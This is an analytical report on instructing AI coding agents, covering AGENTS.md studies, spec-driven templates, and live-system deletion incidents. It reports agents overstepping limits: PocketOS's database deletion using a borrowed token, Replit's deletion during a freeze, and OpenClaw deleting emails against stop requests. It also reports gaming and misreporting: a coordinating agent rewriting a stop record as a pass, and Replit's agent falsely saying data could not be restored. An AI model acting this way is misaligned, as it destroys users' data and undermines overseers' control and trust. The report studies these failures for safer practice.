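Suppose an engineer starts Codex in the folder `services/payments`. As OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains, Codex first reads the engineer's personal file, which applies to all projects. It then reads the files at the top of the repository, in `services` and in `services/payments`, skipping any that don't exist. It joins the texts in that order and adds them to the prompt.

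If two AGENTS.md files conflict, the one closest to the code takes precedence, and an explicit request from the user overrides both. Codex applies the first rule only by placing the closer file's text later in the prompt. It doesn't compare the instructions or remove the overridden one, so the outcome depends on how the model weighs the two passages.

Codex also stops adding files once their total size reaches 32 KiB, or very roughly 5,000 words. It starts at the top of the repository, so an overlong general file could leave no room for the specific ones that should take precedence.

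Giving the user's instructions priority can also cause trouble. If the engineer writes "delete everything in preview", the agent could treat this as overriding the line about "demo", or treat that line as an exception the engineer took for granted. The official rule seems to support the first reading.

### A shared name without shared content

AGENTS.md has no required fields, and developers can use any headings. The census found at least one rule in the instructions of 98.2% of projects. On average, about half of the statements were rules, 30% were descriptions, and the rest were references such as commands and pointers to other documents. Different projects can have opposite rules. Among projects with rules on code review, 7.0% told reviewers to check style and 7.7% told them not to nitpick it.

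AGENTS.md standardizes little more than the file's name and location so, unlike a construction form, it has no standard wording that could gain a known meaning through common use.

The shared name is still useful because a team using several agents can maintain one file instead of several copies that slowly diverge, as Griffiths (2026) points out in *Measuring AGENTS.md*. It also lets a harness load the instructions automatically, which helps because agents tend not to look for them on their own. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested rules kept in ordinary project documents and found that agents opened the policy file in only 3.5% of 347 runs. These are network benefits in Kahan and Klausner's sense, because they depend on the makers of many tools supporting the same name.

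### Effect on correctness

The largest experiment, by researchers at ETH Zurich and a software company, is *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). It uses 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had written instruction files, and the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, an established benchmark drawn from popular repositories without such files. In each task, an agent tries to recreate a past change to the code and succeeds if its version passes a set of hidden tests.

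Four combinations of model and harness attempted each task with no file and with a file the agent had generated from the code. They also attempted the 138 new tasks with the developers' own file. The figures below are simple averages across the four combinations.

| Tasks | Instruction file | Success | Steps | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 138 new tasks | None | 59.6% | 31.2 | $0.46 |
| 138 new tasks | Generated | 57.8% | 35.2 | $0.56 |
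| 138 new tasks | Developers' own | 62.0% | 34.6 | $0.55 |
| SWE-bench Lite | None | 48.8% | 34.4 | $0.48 |
| SWE-bench Lite | Generated | 48.3% | 36.8 | $0.57 |

Neither kind of file made a statistically significant difference compared with no file. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones, by about four percentage points (7% in relative terms).

Earlier versions of *Evaluating AGENTS.md* were more negative about instruction files. One abstract reported that the files "tend to reduce task success rates", while the latest reports that they do not generally improve those rates. In an earlier version, generated files lowered success by 3% on average and developer-written files raised it by 4%, according to InfoQ's *New Research Reassesses the Value of AGENTS.md Files for AI Coding*. In the latest version, the drop is 2% and the gain is 2.4%. The study therefore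 no longer supports the claim that these files make agents less successful, and its averages never supported that claim for developer-written files.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), a smaller experiment, also found no clear effect. Khatri ran Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three repositories, 288 runs in total. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without an instruction file and 55.6% with one, while Codex passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. Giving the agents a set of reference pages to open when needed didn't help either.

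Khatri examined several runs that had narrowly failed and concluded that the agents had lacked skill rather than information. In one, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired but wrote code that reacted only after a request had failed, a mistake that no fact about the project would have fixed. But the experiment had only 17 tasks, and Khatri estimated by simulation that one of this size would miss even a 30-point effect 43% of the time.

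In the ETH study, improving the task description helped far more than adding a standing instruction file. The researchers had a language model rewrite the SWE-bench task descriptions with clearer steps and expected behaviour. Without any instruction file, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and that of a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, rose from 30.3% to 46.9%. An ordinary delegator would probably see a smaller improvement, because the model that rewrote the descriptions had seen the correct solution, although it was told not to give it away. All 138 new tasks in the study had similarly detailed descriptions, which may have reduced the benefit of adding an instruction file.

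### Effect on time and cost

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found that the file saved time. They ran Codex on 124 past changes from 10 repositories, with and without the file. With it, median runtime fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds (28.64%), and median output tokens fell by 16.58%. They didn't test whether the code was correct, but they inspected 50 results to make sure the agent had made a serious attempt.

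Faster runs aren't necessarily cheaper, because an agent also reads a great deal of text. The median total token count in this study hardly changed. By contrast, Gloaguen and colleagues found that the full cost of running the model rose by around 20%.

The tasks in the Lulla study were also smaller, with changes of at most 100 lines, while the ETH tasks averaged 119 lines and ran to almost 2,000. Lulla and colleagues chose files that described the project's structure and conventions, and they suggest that these descriptions spared the agent some exploration. The ETH team tested that idea and found that overviews did not help agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps. The time saving may well be real for small changes, but its cause is uncertain.

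A single comparison can mislead. When Griffiths first tried a twelve-line file on one repository, the run with the file was 44% slower on the harder task. Over five runs in each condition, the median was 9% to 10% better with the file on that task and 27% faster on an easier one. These results cover only one agent, and Griffiths published them through the foundation that maintains the format.

In one of Khatri's repositories, the instruction file warned that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average attempt was about 10 minutes shorter. There were too few tasks to rule out chance, but the warning may explain the time saved.

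### Why extra instructions cost money

The ETH team attributed the higher costs to agents following the instructions in the files. Agents used a package installer called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. With an instruction file, they also ran more tests, searched more of the code and read more files.

File length had no clear relationship with cost or success, so the instructions in a file seem to matter more than its length. When the researchers removed the section on testing from generated files, GPT-5.2's costs fell by 21% on the new tasks and 16% on SWE-bench Lite. Success did not change significantly on either.

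Agents don't follow every kind of instruction so readily. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared 2,053 instructions from real files with the changes agents had made to the same projects. Average compliance was 59.8%, but agents followed most instructions either always or never. The ETH team mainly looked at whether agents used the tools a file named, which is probably one of the easier instructions to follow.

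### Rules that the tests can't check

Hidden tests can't measure the value of a prohibition. If an agent fixes a bug in the ticket shop but also deletes "demo", the run still counts as a success as long as the fix passes every test. Only a separate compliance score, like the one in AM-Bench, would reveal such a breach. The experiments also ran in isolated copies of each project, where an agent had no live service to damage.

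This objection is sound, but it doesn't show that prohibitions are worth much. A prohibition helps only if the agent would otherwise have done the forbidden thing and obeys the rule when it has one:

value per task = chance of the act without the rule × share of cases the rule prevents × harm

None of Griffiths's runs touched the project's protected files, with or without AGENTS.md, so the prohibition had no visible effect. But only ten runs were done without AGENTS.md, and an agent that touches protected files in 10% of runs would have about a one-in-three chance of never touching them in ten runs.

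Rare accidents can justify a rule and still be almost impossible to study this way. Suppose an agent would delete an important service in one task out of 200, the rule prevents half of these deletions, and each takes 20 hours to repair. The rule then saves

0.005 × 0.5 × 1,200 minutes = 3 minutes

per task, which is plenty for one line of text. Yet a study would need roughly 9,000 runs with the rule and as many without it to detect the difference reliably.

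The share of cases that a rule prevents is the most doubtful part of this calculation. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, agents followed rules that required an extra step, such as running a check, but not rules that required them to refrain from something. If this applies to instruction files too, agents may be least likely to follow the rules that could prevent the most harm. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration". For anything the agent must never do, its documentation recommends a hook, which is a small program that can block an action before it happens.

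More common rules are easier to test. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) introduces 121 tasks with separate scores for whether the code works and whether the agent followed the project's conventions. Such scores could show whether a line about generated files changes the agent's behavior.

The objection does nothing to rescue overviews. They exist to help agents find the right code, and the ETH team measured that directly.

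### What belongs in the file

The facts most worth including in AGENTS.md are those an agent can't easily discover and would probably get wrong. *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) suggests asking whether each instruction would change what the agent does. The open-source project Kubo has an instruction that passes this test. It tells agents to use the project's own build command because the usual one, which a competent programmer could easily choose, omits required settings.

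Warnings about slow tests also belong in AGENTS.md, as do boundaries that name the exact folder and the right alternative. "Write clean code" does not belong there, because it states no decision about the project. Prohibitions on irreversible acts should be included even without benchmark evidence, preferably with a permission setting that enforces them.

Private projects may need more. One developer quoted by InfoQ argues that the most useful content is specialized knowledge that agents can't infer from the code, which is common inside companies and rare in public repositories. The sales team's use of "demo" is an example. Descriptions are also more useful when a project has no other documentation. After the ETH team deleted all other documents from the repositories, generated files improved success by 2.7% on average.

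Repeating existing documentation in AGENTS.md brings little benefit. The extra cost in the ETH study was about ten cents a task, or $100 a month for a company that runs 1,000 tasks. That is small compared with the cost of an engineer's time, so clutter may be a better reason to keep the file short. Anthropic advises fewer than 200 lines because agents follow longer files less reliably, although it gives no figures for that claim.

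Every line also needs maintenance, much like the clauses that lawyers copy from old contracts. If the ticket company speeds up its tests and nobody removes the line about the 25-minute wait, its agents may go on skipping checks that now take seconds. Sharma found that agents themselves had written or co-written 22% of the changes to instruction files in GitHub's most popular projects in October and November 2026, leaving out one unusual case.

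## Specification templates for software projects: Spec Kit, Kiro and OpenSpec

Files like AGENTS.md leave out the goal of each task. In spec-driven development, a developer and an agent set out the goal in documents before the agent writes any code. GitHub's Spec Kit, Amazon's Kiro and Fission AI's OpenSpec are widely used tools that supply templates for these documents.

Teams differ in how long they keep their specifications. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) describes three levels of commitment. A "spec-first" team writes a specification for one task and may then discard it, while a "spec-anchored" team keeps it and updates it as the feature changes. At the highest level, "spec-as-source", people edit only the specification and leave the code to agents.

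### One feature in Spec Kit

Suppose the engineer at the ticket company wants a program that cleans up old previews every night. Installing Spec Kit adds files to the project, including templates for the specification, the plan and the task list (Microsoft, 2025). The engineer also writes a "constitution", a short list of principles for the whole project. One might be that no program may delete customer data.

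The engineer then types `/speckit.specify` and a sentence or two about the feature. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) advises people to describe what they want and why, and to leave out technical details. The engineer writes, "Delete old previews automatically, so that we stop paying for servers nobody uses." The agent expands this into a full specification, which might include these lines:

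```
FR-001: The program MUST delete a preview 14 days after its
        proposal closes.
FR-002: The program MUST NOT change anything outside "preview".
FR-003: The program MUST handle previews that have no proposal.
        [NEEDS CLARIFICATION: keep or delete?]
```

The agent has marked one gap and filled another without flagging it. Nobody gave it the figure of 14 days, and the engineer, who wants 30, has to read the draft to find and correct it. Spec Kit can also have the agent ask questions and add the answers to the specification. Here, the engineer explains that the sales team's "demo" has no proposal and must stay.

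Next comes `/speckit.plan`, where the engineer gives technical directions, such as which programming language to use and where to find the closing dates. The agent writes a plan with sections on architecture and data, and checks it against the constitution. `/speckit.tasks` then breaks the plan into steps:

```
T001  List the previews and their proposal numbers
T002  Look up when each proposal closed
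T003  Test that a preview with no proposal survives
T004  Delete previews that qualify
```

The optional command `/speckit.analyze` checks that the documents agree with one another, according to Microsoft's *Examine the GitHub Spec Kit*. For example, it might flag that the specification calls for a list of deletions that no task produces. Finally, `/speckit.implement` has the agent carry out the tasks.

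### How Kiro and OpenSpec differ

Kiro follows a similar sequence of requirements, design and tasks inside Amazon's own code editor, while Spec Kit and OpenSpec each work with about 30 agents. The tools differ more in who approves the documents and what happens to them afterwards. The table is based on a comparison in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026).

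| | Spec Kit | Kiro | OpenSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specification covers | One requested change | One feature | One capability of the system, with a separate file for each change |
| Human approval | The user starts each step | Between phases | None required |
| After the work is finished | The team decides whether to keep the specification up to date | The team updates it as the feature changes | The tool merges the change into the capability's specification and archives the change file |

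If the ticket company later extends the limit from 30 days to 60, an OpenSpec user writes a short file describing only that change. Once the agent has made the change, OpenSpec updates the main specification to 60 days and keeps the file as a record.

### EARS: fixed sentence patterns for requirements

EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, deals with the wording of individual sentences, which can be vague even in a template with good headings. Alistair Mavin and colleagues at Rolls-Royce developed it while working on safety regulations for jet engine controls and presented it at a requirements engineering conference in 2009. Kiro's documentation recommends it for acceptance criteria.

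Take the requirement "The program should clean up old previews safely." In EARS, it might become five sentences.

| Pattern | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Always: The system shall Y | The program shall record every deletion. |
| Event: When X, the system shall Y | When a proposal has been closed for 30 days, the program shall delete its preview. |
| State: While X, the system shall Y | While a backup is running, the program shall delete nothing. |
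| Unwanted situation: If X, then the system shall Y | If a preview has no proposal, then the program shall keep it and email the engineer. |
| Optional feature: Where X, the system shall Y | Where a preview has its own database, the program shall keep the database. |

The EARS patterns require the writer to name a condition and a response, which is how "old" became 30 days and "safely" became four separate rules. But the writer can still choose poorly. "When a preview is old, the program shall delete it" is valid EARS and as ambiguous as the original. The patterns also can't help with a gap the writer hasn't noticed.

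### How developers use the templates

Agarwal and colleagues collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public repositories, in a study first released in August 2026. Those totals overstate serious use, because one account that generates apps automatically owned 13,749 of the repositories, and only 923 repositories had 100 or more stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. The researchers therefore examined 266 active repositories with at least ten stars more closely. They also analysed Reddit discussions and interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built spec-driven tools. Comparing those eight with the other 13 showed where practice differs from what the tools' makers recommend.

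Most of the makers want a specification to cover what the software should do, with the technical design in a separate file, but most users put both in the specification. In the 266 repositories, an estimated 77.6% of specifications contained implementation detail, and in 58.2% it filled a section or more. Users added it when they thought a task was too hard for the agent, or when the agent had no access to information it needed, such as how an internal system reports errors.

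About 82% of the specifications described new features, and interviewees generally skipped the process for bugs, small jobs and emergencies. They made those decisions individually, and nobody described a team rule for what needs a specification.

Users reviewed specifications less thoroughly than the tool makers' own practice would suggest. Most read them only in part or had another agent check them. In the repositories, 98.3% of specification files had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on specific lines. Some teams may have discussed their specifications elsewhere, but the repositories contain little evidence of the careful joint review that the documents are supposed to allow.

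Almost no interviewee used a tool as published, a pattern similar to the heavy amendment of construction forms in Australia. The files still mostly keep their tool's headings, but of the 40 headings that appeared in most files of at least one document type, 30 were common in only that type. The industry has no shared form, so a reviewer who knows OpenSpec's layout would have to learn Spec Kit's separately.

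Most interviewees said agents worked more reliably with a specification, but they couldn't separate this from improvements in the models. One team reported on Reddit that working from specifications used two to three times as many tokens as ordinary prompting and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team could not show that the code was any better.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit may come from people working out what they want before they delegate. If so, a plain paragraph written with equal care might work as well as a template. They propose an experiment that could settle the question by comparing results on the same tasks when people write a specification and give it to the agent, write one but withhold it, or write none. If agents did as well when the specification was withheld as when they received it, they would hardly need the document.

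Sharing specifications seems to help mainly when the whole team takes part. In a few organizations where developers and other staff exchanged them, people reported understanding one another's work better. Developers working alone did not see this benefit, and those who tried to introduce the method to colleagues often met resistance. As with handoffs on a hospital ward, a format shared within one team seems more valuable than an industry-wide one.

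### Specification quality and bug fixes

People can't tell from a template whether they have written enough. Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried to address this in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* by scoring the specifications, plans and tasks of 114 repositories. They took seven qualities from ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, an international standard for requirements engineering. For example, a requirement should be unambiguous, verifiable and singular, meaning it states only one thing. They added three more to cover dependencies, the separation of requirements from design, and planning information.

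Two researchers gave each repository up to three points per quality, for a maximum of 30. They then studied the best examples and identified 40 practices, such as marking unresolved decisions and listing what is out of scope. One repository set a limit of five seconds on networks of up to 500 devices instead of the usual "fast". A majority of 15 practitioners endorsed every practice. One practitioner said their team writes "must" because an agent may treat "should" as optional.

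Claudino and colleagues also compared the repositories' scores with their code and history. The groups below are roughly the bottom and top thirds, and the figures are medians.

| Measure | Lowest scores (18 or less) | Highest scores (23 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of commits that fix bugs | 20.4% | 11.8% |
| Contributors | 3 | 12.5 |
| Total commits | 439 | 942 |
| Bugs per 1,000 lines of code | 0.248 | 0.235 |
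| Security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | 0.178 | 0.092 |
| Complexity score per 1,000 lines | 162.3 | 137.2 |

The large gap in bug-fix commits (saved changes to the repository) doesn't show that good specifications prevent bugs. The high-scoring projects had about four times as many contributors, and a bigger team may write better specifications because more people need to read them. It may also test more thoroughly or have more experienced members. Claudino and colleagues did not adjust for any of these differences, and they say the results can't establish a cause.

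The measure itself is also a share, so it can fall without any reduction in bugs. Multiplying the medians gives a rough illustration:

lowest scores: 0.204 × 439 ≈ 90 fixes
highest scores: 0.118 × 942 ≈ 111 fixes

The better-specified projects may have made just as many fixes but many more commits of other kinds. Some of those other commits would be edits to the specifications, which automatically lower the share of commits that are fixes.

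If good specifications prevent bugs, the top group's code should contain fewer of them. Automated analysis found almost the same number in the top and bottom groups, and the difference was not statistically significant. Across all the repositories, higher scores were weakly associated with slightly fewer bugs. For vulnerabilities, the top and bottom groups differed significantly, but there was no significant trend across the full range of scores. Automated analysis would also miss many misunderstandings, because a program that deletes previews after 14 days instead of 30 can still be free of detectable bugs.

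### Does it matter what kind of specification an agent gets?

Experiments can avoid these problems by giving the same agent the same task with different specifications. *Skeleton Coding* (Golatkar, Achille et al., 2026) generated several kinds of specification from the code of existing programs. Four models, which could not see the code, then tried to rebuild each program from a task description and one specification, and the researchers tested the results.

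Some specifications covered only the program's behaviour, as EARS sentences or as a set of tests. Others covered its structure, either in a prose design document or as a code skeleton, which lists the program's functions and what each must do but leaves them empty. Part of a skeleton for the cleanup program might look like this:

```
// Days since the proposal closed. ok is false if there is none.
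func DaysClosed(p Preview) (days int, ok bool)

// True only if ok is true and days is at least 30.
func MayDelete(p Preview) bool
```

On one benchmark, agents given only the task description passed 71.7% of tests on average, and structural specifications raised this to 89.2%. On a harder benchmark, structural specifications raised the pass rate from 29.0% to 74.2%. Behavioural specifications, including EARS, added at most 9.4 percentage points. Skeletons also led to better results than prose designs, even when the researchers made the prose several times longer.

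Adding correct but very fine-grained rules to the best skeletons lowered performance, especially for the smaller models.

Golatkar and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why structure helps. Tests narrow down the programs an agent might write, but how quickly they do so depends on the program's design. They construct two skeletons, A and B, that each allow 2^d different programs, only one of which is correct. The number of tests needed to identify it is

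A: 2^d − 1
B: d

With d = 10, each skeleton allows 1,024 programs. Under A, each test eliminates one wrong program, so it takes 1,023 tests. Under B, each test eliminates half of the wrong ones, so ten are enough. Testing under A is like finding a number between 1 and 1,024 by asking "Is it 7?", while testing under B is like asking "Is it above 512?" Someone who leaves the design to the agent can't know which situation they are in, so they can't tell whether their tests are sufficient. The two skeletons are deliberately extreme, and real programs presumably fall in between.

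These results support the users who put technical detail in their specifications, against the makers' advice. But the skeletons came from finished, working programs, so they already contained good design decisions. An engineer starting a new feature would have to make those decisions first, and might get them wrong. The experiment measures how much a good design helps an agent, but most people couldn't supply a design that good in advance.

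*CodeSpec* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a design that an agent reads with one that a computer can check. The system first works out how the parts of a new feature should connect, then turns that design into two sets of automatic checks. One set tests whether the parts exist and connect properly, and the other tests whether they behave as intended. The agent runs the checks as it works and fixes what fails.

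On 30 tasks, agents using the full system, which keeps the design in a checkable form, passed an average of 70.7% of the tests, compared with 62.6% for agents with no specification. When the researchers gave agents the same design as text, they did about as well as with the checkable version on instructions under 3,000 words. On instructions of 3,000 to 5,000 words, agents passed 71.8% of the tests with the checkable version and 43.8% with the text version. This fits the idea that agents lose track of written designs during long jobs, although splitting 30 tasks by length leaves few in each group.

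The gains look smaller when measured by completed tasks. On a larger set of 200 tasks, CodeSpec completed 28, compared with 25 for a simple agent that cost about half as much to run. The same model also interprets the request and writes the checks, so if it interprets "old" as "created long ago" when the user meant something else, its work can still pass. Checkable specifications therefore help mainly with departures from a stated design, and much less with gaps in the original request.

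### The burden of review

Many developers object that the method has them read documents instead of code, when they don't want to read either. The median Spec Kit specification in the repositories Agarwal and colleagues examined was 1,286 words long, not counting the plan and tasks. One practitioner in the EPIC study doubted that anyone would read everything agents produce.

Some tool makers reply that a short specification is much easier to review than the code it replaces. Reading 1,286 words takes perhaps six or seven minutes, and correcting "14 days" at that stage takes almost no effort. But this saves time only if the developer then reviews less code, and one interviewee said that verifying the code took as many hours as before.

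It is more practical to read selectively. Agarwal and colleagues noticed that most interviewees who set or checked the acceptance criteria, or reviewed the agent's tests, did not describe verification as a problem, though they can't show that this prevented defects. Still, if a developer has ten minutes, the goal, the limits and the acceptance criteria seem like the right parts to read, because a person can most easily catch a misunderstanding there. An agent that writes the specification, the code and the tests can repeat the same misunderstanding in all three.

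### Specifications that drift from the code

Code can also differ from its specification. Suppose the specification gives a limit of 30 days and the program uses 60. Agarwal and colleagues call this implementation drift if the agent departed from a clear instruction, and spec decay if the team later changed the limit to 60 and forgot to update the specification. An automatic check can detect the mismatch, but a person has to decide which number is right.

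Repository records show little about how often specifications become outdated. In the sample, 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded commit. This is weak evidence of neglect because many of the files are archived descriptions of finished changes, which nobody needs to update, and OpenSpec moves those files in a way that hides their earlier history. Among OpenSpec's main specifications, which are supposed to be kept current, 47% had a single commit and 30% had three or more.

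Defenders of the method reply that OpenSpec's merging step updates the main specification after each change, and that teams can turn acceptance criteria into tests that run whenever the code changes. Teams can also delete a specification once the feature works, so that it can't mislead anyone later. None of these is a complete solution. One tool maker's verification command worked only about half the time, and a team that deletes its specifications loses the record of what it intended.

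Technical detail makes decay worse. Three-quarters of the specifications with implementation detail named specific functions, files, software versions or similar details, which programmers often change without altering what the program does. The detail that helped agents in the skeleton experiment could therefore mislead another agent a year later. Agarwal and colleagues recommend marking such detail as applying only to the current change, which would keep most of the benefit.

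### Waterfall planning and late changes

This resembles waterfall development, in which a team completes the requirements, then the design, then the code. Waterfall became notorious for thick documents that were out of date before the software was ready. People often discover what they want only when they see something working, and several of the people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed kept refining their specifications as they built.

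The usual reply is that specifications now take much less work. An agent can draft one in minutes and read it in ordinary language, and each one usually covers a single feature. Someone who discovers a new requirement can revise the specification and have new code the same day. This is a good answer if the workflow makes late changes easy, but not all workflows do.

In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) examined their own use of a strict spec-driven workflow. It has six stages, and the user must approve each document before the next stage begins. During the coding stage, a coordinating agent assigns tasks to other agents, which change only the files each task lists. After each group of tasks, the coordinating agent compares the project's files with an earlier inventory and is supposed to stop if it finds a change that no task declared.

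Abdo and Brom applied it to nine features in seven projects, including software, books and the paper itself. In 247 checks, the coordinating agent reported undeclared changes 11 times. Six came from a program that syncs files with cloud storage, three from requests that Abdo and Brom had made or authorized during the work, and one from a verification command. Only one came from an agent carrying out a task; the agent had run an extra check and left some files behind.

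The three requests are a small version of the waterfall problem. The workflow had no procedure for accepting a new requirement after coding had started, so the users bypassed the workflow. Construction contracts have long included such a procedure because clients also change their minds. Abdo and Brom suggest adding an amendment that the user approves and the check would then require, but they haven't tested it.

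The coordinating agent also failed to follow a clear rule, stopping in only four of the 11 cases. In another, it recorded a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change the record to a pass. The script edited the wrong line, so the original entry remained. On another occasion, it asked whether to replace some figures in a book, misread an unclear reply as consent, and added four tasks to the approved list. A reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved them, but the coordinating agent sent them out for execution within two minutes.

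Better wording would have helped with the unclear reply, but the stop rule was already explicit. Abdo and Brom conclude that software outside the model should probably run the checks and enforce the stops. Their evidence is limited because they designed the workflow, were its only users, and didn't compare it with working without it. An agent also kept most of the records and did the analysis.

The reviewing agent's reports suggest that the approval stages may have helped catch problems before implementation. In the four projects with surviving reports, the agent's first review found problems serious enough to block progress in 15 of 20 documents, including every specification. The most common were technical claims without evidence, acceptance criteria that depended on opinion, and tests that nobody could run as written. Nobody checked how many of these were real defects, but a person can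 fix an untestable criterion quickly if they find it before an agent builds to it.

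## Deletions on live systems and the UnderSpecBench experiment

A developer can usually fix a misunderstood feature before customers see it, but an agent working on a live system can do lasting damage in seconds, as three widely reported deletions show. Most of the public information about these incidents comes from the people who lost data and the companies whose products were involved, and their accounts differ on some important points.

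### PocketOS: a token from an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

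The agent's login details didn't work, and it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The agent sent a single command, which deleted the live database within nine seconds.

Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane had complained that customers couldn't restrict tokens to one environment. Abdelwahab replies that they could, but admits that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. Both agree that the command took effect immediately. Anyone deleting the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it.

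Crane first reported that the newest usable backup was three months old. Railway later recovered the data, and its chief executive told ABC News that this took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact (Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). By then, PocketOS's customers had spent a Saturday with no booking records for the people arriving to collect cars.

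Ji and colleagues treat the incident as a gap in the instructions, because the instruction did not enforce the intended limit to staging. Crane treats it as a breach of the project's explicit safety rules. When the agent explained itself afterwards, it quoted a rule against running destructive "git commands" the user hadn't requested. Git tracks changes to code, so the rule didn't literally cover deleting a database. But its purpose was clear, and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. This looks more like a breach than a gap, although the rule was narrower than it should have been.

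The agent also wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. If so, a line such as "change nothing outside staging" might not have helped, because the agent would have thought it was complying. But a model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* notes that models generate such text from patterns and may apologize to please the user.

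A fuller brief could have included "If a login fails, stop and ask me", which covers the point where things went wrong. It should also have named the token to use. The ticket company's brief has the line "Use only the access you already have", but an agent could take that to include any token it finds on the computer.

### Replit: a freeze that did not hold

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was testing a coding agent made by Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted live records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze". SFist (2025) reported that, in Lemkin's screenshots, the agent also wrote that it had disregarded a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The freeze and the directive both clearly covered the deletion, so a template with a "Constraints"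 heading would have added nothing.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the agent had deleted live data and called this "unacceptable". He promised to separate development databases from live ones, improve data recovery tools and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. These changes suggest that the freeze had been a request to the model that the software did not enforce. SaaStr later wrote that freeze violations remained "a large issue". According to Replit's current documentation, the agent works with a development database, so its changes there don't directly alter live data.

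The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but he did. The Stack quotes Replit documentation describing a rollback feature that covered database changes. A line in the brief on how to restore data might have helped with the recovery, because Lemkin could have checked the agent's claim against it. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

### The OpenClaw mailbox: an instruction lost on the way

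Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email in February 2026. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, she said she had asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test mailbox, but on her real one the agent started deleting messages without her approval.

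Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and everything the agent reads uses some of it. When the window is nearly full, the harness compacts the older text by replacing it with a shorter summary. A summary of Yue's request might keep the instruction to clean up the mailbox and drop the one to wait. The test mailbox was presumably too small to trigger compaction, so her successful trial couldn't have revealed the problem.

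Long tasks may involve many compactions. If each had a 95% chance of preserving an instruction, the instruction would survive ten of them only about 60% of the time:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

Compaction can't fully explain what happened, because Yue told the agent to stop three times in three minutes while it was deleting, and those messages were new. The harness may not have passed them on until the agent finished its current run of commands, but that is a guess. Yue had also removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find and said she didn't know whether she had missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She finally had to shut the agent down on the computer running it. It is unclear how much she lost. AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry says only that the agent "reportedly tried to delete" her emails.

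Yue's wording was clear, so a longer brief would not have prevented the problem, and the extra text would have filled the context window slightly sooner. A standard format could have helped, because if limits always appear in a field called "Constraints", a harness can copy that field word for word after each compaction instead of leaving it to the summary. Yue's limit was half of a sentence in a chat message. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent afterwards offered to save her request as a permanent rule, which would help only if the harness kept loading it.

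### Later incidents

A simpler case of confusion between environments occurred in July 2026. *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for the test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. No borrowed token was involved, so naming the exact database might well have prevented the loss.

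Other incidents are harder to classify. In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television series, and the backup had failed. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor". But Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* found no reports of what the agent's job on the server was, so outsiders can't tell whether its instructions had a gap.

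Incidents also can't show how often agents do this, because nobody writes an article about an agent that deleted the right thing.

### How UnderSpecBench works

In July 2026, Ji and colleagues published UnderSpecBench, which tests agents on vague instructions for running and maintaining software. It has 69 families of tasks, such as restarting a service, silencing an alert or deleting old code branches. The researchers based each family on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool.

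They wrote one fully explicit instruction for each family, then produced 31 variants by swapping phrases in and out. Three things vary:

- **Clarity of action** has four levels. The clearest states the action in full. Vaguer ones remove context and add hints that the system is live.
- **Certainty of target** also has four levels, from an exact name to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several objects.
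- **Reach of the consequences** has two levels. The instruction places the work either on a contained system or on a shared or live one, where a mistake would affect other people and be impossible to undo.

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings per family and 69 × 32 = 2,208 prompts. Five combinations of model and harness attempted them in isolated copies of the systems, with confirmation prompts switched off. A program then compared each system's state before and after the run.

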